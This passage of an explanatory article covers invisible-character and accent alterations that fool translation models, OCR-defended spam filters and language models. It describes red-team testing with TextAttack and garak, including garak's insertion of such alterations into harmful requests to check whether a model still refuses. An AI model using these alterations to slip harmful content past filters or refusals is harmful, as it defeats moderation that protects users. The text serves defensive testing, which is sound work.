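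Added accents also defeat models that read text as images. In *When Vision Fails*, one such model, which translated German to English, scored 57.9 on chrF with unaltered text and 24.5 with five added accents. The OCR-defended system did about as badly.

### Testing against an attacker who adapts

The two tests of the OCR defence had such different results largely because of what the attacker knew. In 2021 the researchers reused alterations they had found by attacking the unprotected translation model. In 2023 they attacked the defended system itself, looking for alterations it handled badly. The second kind of test is a better guide to how long a defence will last, because spammers and other senders will also change their methods when the old ones stop working.

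In such a test, a company should let the attack program query the complete filter, including its cleaning and OCR steps. Testing only the classifier could flag alterations that cleaning would remove and miss those that damage the OCR text. The test should also include harmless messages with unusual characters, to count false alarms.

The open-source library TextAttack can automate much of this. Its version of the *Bad Characters* attacks covers all four kinds of alteration. It queries a model through a "wrapper", code that passes text to the model and returns its scores, and a tester can put the entire filter inside the wrapper. The program allows one alteration per text by default, so the tester should also run it with settings that allow more. A company could repeat the test every time it updates its filter.

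garak, a tool for finding weaknesses in language models, has a simpler test. It puts the same four kinds of alteration into harmful requests, also one at a time by default, and checks whether the model still refuses. The documentation calls this a "just try everything" strategy. It is useful as a routine check, but it does not use the model's answers to search for a better attack, as differential evolution does.

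Neither of these ready-made tests includes accents, so a filter could pass both and still fail in the way the 2023 study describes. A company has to add new kinds of alteration as researchers and spammers find them. A moderator can check a single suspicious message for imperceptible alterations by pasting it into the browser tool on Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues' website.

### Signals outside the text

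A filter can also consider who sent a message, where its links lead and how the account has behaved. The best evidence that this helps comes from the 2026 email campaign, in which over 99% of messages triggered at least one check that did not depend on the hidden characters. Some of those checks still used the wording, and Microsoft was measuring its own product, so the figure does not show how well sender reputation works alone. But adding an invisible character takes a spammer almost no effort, whereas new domains and accounts take time or money.

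Spammers can also try to avoid these checks, as the senders in that campaign did by using disposable domains and a reputable marketing platform. There is less evidence about account behaviour, and the Weibo experiment does not show whether altered spelling was why the accounts were blocked. A strict rule against new accounts would hurt honest newcomers and people who open anonymous accounts to avoid persecution.

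A sender's reputation helps little with contracts. A respected law firm may send a deceptive draft without knowing that its client changed the file, so the reviewer has to check the document itself.
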